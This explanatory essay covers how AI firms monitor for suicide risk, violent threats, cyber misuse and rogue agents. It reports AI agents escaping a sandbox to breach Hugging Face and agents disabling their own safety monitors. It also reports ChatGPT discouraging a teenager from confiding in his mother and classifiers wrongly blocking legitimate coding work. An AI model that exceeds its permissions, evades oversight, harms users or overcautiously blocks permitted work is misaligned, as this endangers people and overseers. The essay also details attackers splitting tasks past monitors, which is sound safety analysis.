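In August 2025, OpenAI said only that it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. The newer policy is a firmer commitment and allows for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, but the threat still has to be imminent. That condition covers an attack announced for tomorrow much more clearly than alarming messages in June from someone who kills people the following February. A reviewer who found a threat credible but not imminent would still have no clear instruction to call the police.

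### Where the response can break down

The two cases show why better detection would only partly solve the problem. Sometimes a system misses the danger. OpenAI gives the example of someone who says they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have made them feel invincible. ChatGPT might have treated this as playful and encouraged it. Better classifiers, better training and giving the model more of the person's earlier messages can help here.

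In other cases, a system detects the danger but no action follows, as the Raine family alleges. A more accurate classifier might have added a few more flags to the 377, but a rule requiring a particular action at a certain score, or after a certain number of flags in a week, would have helped.

A company's response can also fail to help. Closing an account leaves the user with the same intentions, and the company can no longer see what they do next. A banned user can also return, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. When a user is suicidal, the chatbot's reply is the first intervention, and it can make matters worse. ChatGPT at one point discouraged Raine from speaking to his mother about his pain, according to a Guardian account quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

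Finally, reviewers may recognise the danger and have no agreed point at which the company must tell somebody. If British Columbia's account is right, this is what happened with Tumbler Ridge. No classifier can fix it, because the threshold depends on how people weigh a missed attack against a false report. In simple terms, reporting a user does more good than harm when:

p × chance that a report prevents the attack × harm of the attack > (1 − p) × harm of a false report

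Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to an innocent person's home, and a report has a 10% chance of preventing it. The company should then report any user whose probability of attacking is above about 1%. Among users just above that line, it would report about 100 innocent people for every real attacker. Someone who considers a false report ten times worse would set the line at about 9%. Because reasonable people will disagree about these weights, the company has good reason to set them before an emergency instead of leaving each reviewer to guess.

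### Monitors that follow a whole conversation

A monitor that scores each message separately will miss danger that becomes clear only from many messages together. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in danger, and a certain kind of hopeless message is three times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. Each new message of this kind then triples the odds that the user is in danger. (The numbers are invented.)

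| Hopeless messages | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 999 | 69% |

No single message would justify an alarm, but seven together might. However, this calculation treats each message as independent evidence. A novelist writing about a suicidal character could easily send seven such messages in an afternoon, and once it was clear that they were for a novel, the later ones would add very little evidence of danger. A monitor that just multiplied the odds would still estimate a 69% chance that the novelist was in danger. Monitors have to use context to distinguish the novelist from someone who is at risk.

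OpenAI uses a separate model, trained for safety reasoning, to write "safety summaries", which are brief factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user tells ChatGPT on Monday about a plan to hurt a colleague and on Wednesday asks an ordinary-looking question about the colleague's routine, the note should make ChatGPT more cautious in the second conversation.

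OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant internally using several conversations with the same simulated user. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within a single long conversation, where updated policies and training produced the gains, the improvements were 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we don't know how often the model still fails. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

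The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. Mistakes matter more in a note than in a single reply because the note can affect several later conversations. If a note recorded a character's plan in a short story as the user's own, ChatGPT could treat an innocent person as dangerous until the note expired. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes, but too few people would get such an incorrect note to affect that result much.

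Safety summaries depend on ChatGPT using the information well. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a different design, in which a second model controls what the first can say. The idea comes from robotics, where a learned controller may work well on average but still need a separate layer to stop the robot from touching a hot stove. In the paper's system, Grounded Observer, a base model proposes a reply and an observer model checks it against written constraints. If the reply breaks a constraint, the system can block it, have the base model write another or steer the conversation elsewhere.

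The observer checks each reply in the context of the conversation. In control theory terms, the conversation so far is the state, the next reply is the action, and the constraints define which actions are allowed in which states. For example, a developer could write a rule that once a user has mentioned self-harm, no reply may advise them to hide it from their family. The observer would then reject "Maybe keep this to yourself for now," though the same reply might be reasonable advice about a surprise party. Developers can add or change these constraints without retraining the base model.

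Ramnauth and colleagues applied the framework to small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools, and report that it reduced drift into undesirable behaviour in all three. None of these settings closely resembles a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom discuss suicide for research, fiction or other harmless reasons. The researchers also say the system can't provide absolute guarantees, because it has to estimate the state of the conversation and rules such as "be empathetic" are hard to define precisely. If the observer doesn't detect a disclosure of self-harm, it won't apply the rule that depends on that disclosure.

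The observer also controls only the chatbot's replies. It could prevent harmful advice in a case like Raine's, but it would not alert a parent or doctor that someone was in danger.

### Privacy, false alarms and trust

Closer monitoring can harm the people it is meant to protect. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, warns that human moderation would raise privacy concerns, according to eWeek. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a false alarm could expose those messages to a stranger or send police to the home of someone who was writing a song.

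Reviewing every case would also take thousands of people. If 1.35 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take 225,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 5,600 people. OpenAI therefore has to rely on automated systems to pick out the most urgent cases, and these will miss some urgent cases and flag others that are not urgent.

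People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might report them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 out of 1,000 people at risk would confide in a private chatbot, and 10% of them, or 60 people, would seek help because of its advice. If the chance of an alert reduced the number who confided to 400, 15% of them would have to seek help to match the private chatbot. The real effect could be much smaller or larger, and OpenAI's posts contain no measurements of it.

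These are good reasons to limit who learns about a crisis, but weaker reasons not to look for one. OpenAI already scans conversations automatically for policy violations. Using the same signals to change ChatGPT's reply or offer a helpline earlier reveals nothing more to another person. The loss of privacy increases sharply when an employee reads the chat, and again when OpenAI contacts someone outside the company.

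In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact who could receive notifications when the user might need support. This answers part of the objection to outside alerts, because users agree to the loss of privacy in advance and can choose someone who is likely to help. But it won't reach people who never set it up, and those who feel they have nobody to turn to may be the least likely to do so.

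Teenagers are a harder case because their parents have a claim to know. OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their accounts to their child's. If the system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, the company may notify the parents without showing them the conversation. This protects some of the teenager's privacy while giving an adult a chance to help. But it relies on the parents being safe people to tell, which won't be true in every family.

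According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the boy's parents allege in an October 2026 lawsuit that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and died 23 days later. They also allege that OpenAI notified neither them nor the authorities. If that is right, a message to his parents could have given them more than three weeks to act. An alert to parents is easier to justify than one to the police, since parents can usually start by talking with their child.

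### Whether a company has a duty to warn

Courts in the United States may also influence how much companies report. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several amended lawsuits over the same attack (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

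OpenAI can deny that it has a legal duty to warn and still promise to notify the police of imminent threats without contradicting itself, because a company may choose to do more than the law requires. Without a legal duty, though, people would have to rely on OpenAI to keep that promise and to set a sensible threshold for reporting. If courts recognised a broad duty, companies would have a strong incentive to report doubtful cases to protect themselves. The police might then learn of more attackers, but companies would also report many more innocent people.

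British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not passing on what it knew about a user, while the province's privacy commissioner is investigating whether the company used people's personal information appropriately.

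## Misuse split into harmless-looking requests

A person in crisis may reveal danger gradually while confiding in a chatbot, but a careful attacker can spread the evidence out on purpose by dividing a harmful project into tasks that each look like ordinary work. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign in which attackers used its models this way.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

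In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

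The group built a program that gave Claude a series of technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, from examining the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

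No single request gave the group away. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, according to a shorter post that Anthropic published under the same title. (The post first said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

Over the following ten days, investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

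### Doubts about the evidence

Many security experts were unhappy with how little Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own systems, and said that existing tools could detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated. CyberScoop reported both experts' comments in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

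Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He linked the operators to China because of their choice of targets and their similarities to earlier Chinese groups. They also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work on a Chinese holiday. This schedule is weak evidence, since a group could imitate it. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything.

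These criticisms mostly concern who the attackers were and how much AI helped them. A monitor's ability to recognise GTG-1002's requests depends little on whether the group worked for China. However, only Anthropic has the logs, so its claim that each task looked legitimate is also hard to check. The group both divided up the work and used a false cover story, so the case can't show how well either tactic would have worked alone.

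### The argument from divided tasks

The campaign illustrates a more general argument against judging one exchange at a time:

1. A harmful project can consist entirely of steps that a content policy permits.
2. A monitor that checks only one step can't tell whether it belongs to a harmful project or to honest work.
3. Blocking every such step would block honest users too.

If all of this is true, a developer who relies on such a monitor must either let some harmful projects through or turn away honest users. The same would apply to a developer who relies on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which assess each response together with its request.

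### How much the attacker must already know

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that its parts can be harmless, so a model might provide each one without breaking any rule. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model could supply a forbidden text one letter at a time, but anyone who knew which letters to request would already have the text.

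Splitting a project more finely leaves less for the model to contribute, at least when the attacker lacks knowledge. This gives some protection against the beginners Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop, because someone who doesn't know the steps of a weapons project will struggle to divide it up.

Splitting a task into small requests is much more useful to an attacker who lacks time. Examining hundreds of servers takes even an expert many hours, and a model can do it in small, permitted steps. GTG-1002 seems to have used Claude mainly for this kind of labour. Its tools were mostly standard and free for anyone to download. Klein told CyberScoop that people did the hardest part, building the program that directed Claude, and estimated that the rest would have taken a team of about ten.

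Attackers now depend less on having a skilled team to do this than they did in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now does much of what GTG-1002 had to build itself. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so we can't infer from them how common such attacks are.

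### How much a single request reveals

A monitor may catch a carelessly worded request from a single exchange. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much gets past a monitor when the requests look innocent. They used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, keeping only those that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A smaller model then tried to learn the answers from a larger one, while the guard checked every request and response. The smaller model used a known type of jailbreak in one condition and asked related questions that seemed harmless in the other.

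The researchers scored what the smaller model learned as:

leakage = p × log(p / q)

Here q is the probability that the smaller model assigned to the correct answer beforehand, and p is the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to 81% scores about 0.95, and a rise from 25% to 55% scores about 0.43.

| Smaller model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attempt, biology | Flags per attempt, chemistry |
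|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, harmless-looking questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B, harmless-looking questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The models leaked more in response to the harmless-looking questions in all four comparisons, although the chemistry result for Mistral could easily be due to chance. These questions also set off fewer alarms, even though each attempt typically involved six exchanges. Still, someone who used Mistral to pursue 20 biology questions would set off about seven alarms, which a monitor that kept count might detect. The same person using Llama would set off fewer than one.

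The experiment is good evidence that permitted answers can reveal forbidden knowledge. It is only weak evidence about the real danger, because it used small models from 2024 and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than completing a weapons project.

### Who else needs the blocked step

Blocking suspicious-looking steps also affects honest users. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Anthropic's system blocked the request as a cyber violation. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes similar complaints from other users after the release of Claude Opus 4.7. These complaints show that false alarms happen, but they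 aren't enough to estimate how often.

However, a developer can stop a ten-step project by blocking just one step, provided that the attacker can't skip that step or get help with it elsewhere. The best step to block is therefore one that few honest people need. Purifying a restricted chemical is a plausible example, and Anthropic's constitution already forbids explaining how to do it.

In cybersecurity, it is hard to find an essential step that has almost no honest use. Penetration testers do nearly everything that a criminal does up to the point of misusing the data. The argument that misuse can be split into harmless-looking requests is therefore strongest for hacking, and weaker for projects that do have such a step.

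### What researchers have proved

Several theorems make parts of this argument precise. They concern what the most capable attacker could do, rather than what typical users do.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that checks only a model's outputs. They assume that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Any permitted text might then encode forbidden text, so the filter can exclude all forbidden content only by blocking everything. The proof doesn't cover filters that also check the request or read the model's activations, and Anthropic's newer classifiers do both.

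The 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues deals with leakage across several answers. Suppose a safeguard ensures that each answer leaks no more than ε on average, using the measure above. The total over k answers then has this limit:

total leakage ≤ k × ε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

If the extra term is zero and each answer may leak up to 0.05, 20 answers may leak up to 1.0 in total. To keep the total at 0.05, the developer would have to limit each answer to 0.0025.

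They also describe a safeguard that meets such a limit by sometimes returning nothing. It gives the real answer with this probability:

chance of a real answer = ε / worst possible leakage from one answer

If one answer could leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, users get a real answer 10% of the time. With a limit of 0.0025, that falls to 0.5%. Since an empty answer is worthless, the model's usefulness falls by the same proportion wherever the safeguard applies.

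A more general theorem covers every safeguard that meets the limit. Under it, a model can remain useful to people whose questions have little to do with the forbidden knowledge, so the loss of usefulness mainly affects those who work close to it, such as virologists. To apply these results, a developer would have to know what attackers already believe and what the worst possible question is. The limit on total leakage also assumes that the safeguard ignores earlier exchanges, so one that tracks them might do better.

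Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of result, about disguised harmful requests. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Under that assumption, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because only the model has enough time to uncover the hidden request.

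The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues built a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that flaws that looked equally artificial have led to real losses, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. They also prove a version for output filters that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but this proof also uses a specially constructed model and definition of harm.

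They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This is right if "safe" means no attack can ever succeed, but a filter could stop 99% of the attacks people actually attempt without contradicting any of these theorems. A linear probe also avoids the speed gap in the main proof, because it reads activations the model has already computed.

More computing power might help a filter detect a disguised harmful request, but it wouldn't help with a harmful project split across several requests, because each request is harmless by itself and the filter doesn't have the rest of the project.

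### Following an account over time

Developers can supply some of that missing context by keeping a history of each account. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 10 belong to attackers and 2,000 to penetration testers. All of them ask the model to scan a company's servers, as do 1% of the other users. Only the attackers and testers go through every stage of a break-in within a week. (The numbers are invented.)

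| What the monitor uses | Accounts flagged | Attackers among them |
|---|---|---|
| A single scanning request | About 12,000 | 10 |
| A week of account history | 2,010 | 10 |
| A week of history, leaving out 1,900 verified testers | 110 | 10 |

The history removes about 10,000 false alarms, but not those caused by penetration testers, because their work follows the same pattern as an attack. The company needs to know who the testers are to distinguish them from attackers.

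Monitors that rely on history need time to build it up, and attackers may finish first. In one case from 2026, according to Anthropic, attackers stole bulk data from a software company within hours of first getting access. In another, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that needed a week of history would have been too late for either victim, though it might have protected later victims.

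Account-level penalties can also be unfair to heavy users. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, it began sending suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags can cause all of an account's requests to be rerouted this way, and points to dozens of false alarms that users reported.

Suppose each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and three flags in a month trigger a penalty. If flags are independent, someone who sends 220 harmless requests a month has about a 0.15% chance of a penalty, while a programmer who sends 4,400 has about an 81% chance. Basing the penalty on the share of requests flagged would be fairer, but an attacker could then hide a few harmful requests among thousands of ordinary ones.

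OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected these measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic and planned to move away from account-level checks. That move should spare honest users some trouble. But if the replacement assessed each request separately, it would bring back the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited.

### Linking accounts and reviewing them later

An attacker can evade checks on an account's history by using several accounts. If somebody spreads 20 suspicious tasks evenly over ten accounts, each account has only two. Companies can respond by clustering, which means grouping accounts that appear related, for instance because they share infrastructure, targets or methods. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several groups of criminals that each used their own tools and seemed unconnected. Anthropic's investigators compared the groups' approaches and aims and concluded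 that they were part of the same operation.

Clustering requires the company to compare many people's activity, including that of people who have done nothing suspicious. It can also connect innocent people to an attacker. Colleagues at a security firm might share a network, use the same tools and examine the same client, so a mistaken flag on one of them could cast suspicion on the rest.

Investigators can make such judgements more carefully after the event, when they have more evidence and don't have to decide while a user waits. Delayed review doesn't interrupt users' work, but it can't undo a theft. It still helped in the GTG-1002 case, because Anthropic could warn affected organisations and use what it learned to improve its classifiers. However, it requires the company to keep conversations long enough to investigate them, which exposes honest customers' data to staff and to anyone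 who breaks into its systems.

### Checking who is asking

GTG-1002's operators only had to claim that they were security testers. In trusted-access programmes, developers ask users for evidence to support such claims. Users who pass a check get fewer blocks on sensitive work, so a developer can keep strict limits for everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes such a framework, based on identity and trust, which the company introduced alongside GPT-5.3-Codex.

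Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. OpenAI reviews each request, and approval isn't automatic, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* explains that the checks for individuals cover identity and the use of hardware security keys, which are physical devices that protect an account if its password is stolen.

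Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and independent researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, and the third tier is Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* says the company adjusts its safeguards to each tier, but its usage policy still applies in full. People who haven't joined can still review code for security, fix known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but they may set off the classifiers if they try to analyse malware or confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

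These programmes deal directly with the people whom blocking hurts most, but they have drawbacks. An analyst who discovers an attack on Friday night can't wait for an application to go through. A volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder to prove their credentials than a large company's security team would, and some people have good reasons not to hand over identity documents. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data, so organisations whose agreements prevent this weren't eligible, according to its 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules might therefore have to choose between protecting its clients' data and getting full help with its defences.

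Identity checks also work only if the approved person is the one using the account. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into. These keys let software use a model without a person logging in. The criminals used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's owner was genuine, so rechecking the owner's identity would not have revealed the misuse. A sudden change in the account's activity might have, so verified accounts still need monitoring.

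Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on the more capable Fable and Mythos models. It credits the extra safeguards on those two. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and attackers may have found the other models easier to use.

Stricter monitoring may also push attackers to run their own models, where no provider can watch them or close their accounts. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she was surprised that a state-sponsored group had used Claude when it could have built something in-house.

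## Monitoring agents after the Hugging Face incident

GTG-1002's operators chose their targets and used Claude to attack them. In July 2026, without being asked to, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Checking users' identities or intentions would not have helped, because OpenAI's own researchers were running the agents and the danger came from the models.

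### Judging actions instead of answers

An agent makes a series of tool calls, which may continue for hours. After each call, it receives the result and chooses the next step. A call can delete a database or send a file to a stranger before the agent has written anything to its user.

A single tool call often gives a monitor little evidence of whether an agent is doing harm. Suppose an agent reads a settings file, tests a network connection and uploads an archive. A programmer might want all three steps. But if the archive contains passwords from the settings file and goes to an unknown server, the steps could be a theft. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs information about the earlier steps, the task and what the agent had permission to use.

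An agent can begin an ordinary task with no harmful plan, meet an obstacle and try increasingly questionable ways around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and during limited internal use it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

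A monitor can check an agent's action before it runs, which makes the agent wait, or afterwards, when the monitor can only limit the damage. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an "auto-review" mode that checks first. When an action requires extra permissions, a second model examines the request and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the company's intentions) mostly reviews actions afterwards.

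### What OpenAI noticed before and after the breach

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test tasks.

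Some of those tasks may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. This suggests that a long run on a task with no solution deserves closer monitoring, even if the first few hours look normal.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The later warnings went as follows:

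| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
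| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated and found its agents' likely connection to the intrusion on 20 July |

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model in its monitoring to separate real warnings from everyday noise.

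The June alert came two weeks before the breach. Staff correctly traced it to the evaluation but let the run continue, and a more sensitive detector would not have corrected that decision. When OpenAI responded to the July alert, its incident response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led it to act sooner.

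OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had used them mainly for internal coding. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that reviewed coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account, reports that the misalignment monitors were off during the hacking evaluations. OpenAI had also turned off some of the models' safeguards for those tests.

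The system also had gaps where OpenAI did use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested the version in place until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system also waited for an agent to finish its turn before reviewing it, which suits short tasks much better than long ones. Diario TI reports that the test was a pilot, that OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, and that the testers didn't assess later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

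Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models accessed real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with weapons rather than for an agent that has left its sandbox.

### Four layers of protection

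In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous behaviour, and monitoring. The company relies on them to different degrees as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by customers. A model must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

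OpenAI is least certain how a model will behave during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests can expose weaknesses before a model in training finds them, though a later model may still find one the testers missed.

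Models used inside OpenAI may have access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, because employees need them for practical work. For models with this access, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company monitors all internal uses that involve tools, looking particularly for agents that bypass restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

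Customers get an adapted form of this monitoring when they use tools with models that have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Its coverage is incomplete, and promises not to retain customers' data can limit the context it has. It doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers, which protects privacy and leaves the decision with someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do. But a small business may have nobody available to respond.

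Safeguards that block actions might have helped in July. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, Codex's usual instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to compromise off-limits systems by more than 99%. The auto-review model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran both experiments after the incident, so they don't show how well these safeguards would handle an unfamiliar incident. But they suggest that OpenAI removed a lot of protection when it ran the models without these safeguards.

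### From a cheap check to a human responder

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes how the monitoring layer works. The layer has four stages, numbered 0 to 3.

Stage 0 uses probes on the model's activations to flag anything that might be concerning. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next stage, because it isn't yet sure that the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

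The random sample can show what the probes miss. In an invented example, suppose the probes catch 240 real cases and reviewers find three more in the 5% sample. The unflagged traffic probably contains about 3 / 0.05 = 60 cases, so the probes' recall is about 240 / (240 + 60), or 80%. This estimate would be too high if the reviewers also missed some cases in the sample.

The sample is less useful for catching a particular agent. If an agent's misbehaviour produces ten separate pieces of unflagged traffic, the chance that at least one enters the sample is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 45 pieces, the chance is about 90%.

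At stage 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and start at this stage. For this traffic, the model reviews the agent's work after each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, so that an agent can't work for hours without one.

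If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over at stage 2. It can read the full history, check what an evaluation was supposed to test and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from the sandbox. A separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

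For sensitive work, stage 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence such as network logs. An agent's account of its own actions may be wrong or incomplete, but the logs can show where it connected. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

This monitoring takes a lot of computing power. The version that OpenAI described in August added an estimated 20% to the inference computing it monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). eWeek's figure of a fifth of a computing cluster is too high, because monitors that use 20 units for every 100 used by the monitored models account for a sixth of the total, and the cluster may also do work that nobody monitors. The added 20% is still far above the estimate of less than 1% for Anthropic's newest classifiers, probably because investigating an agent's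 history takes much more computing than scoring a chat.

### Who can stop a run

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Under rules the company announced in August, these teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is a better rule than requiring proof of danger, because an agent could do a lot of damage while people looked for proof.

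Some critical alerts now pause the work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a monitor orders a stop, the model can produce no more output for that job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, so agents can't keep running without this check.

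OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs changes often and many teams write it. Two OpenAI agents showed why that choice matters in October, when they disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

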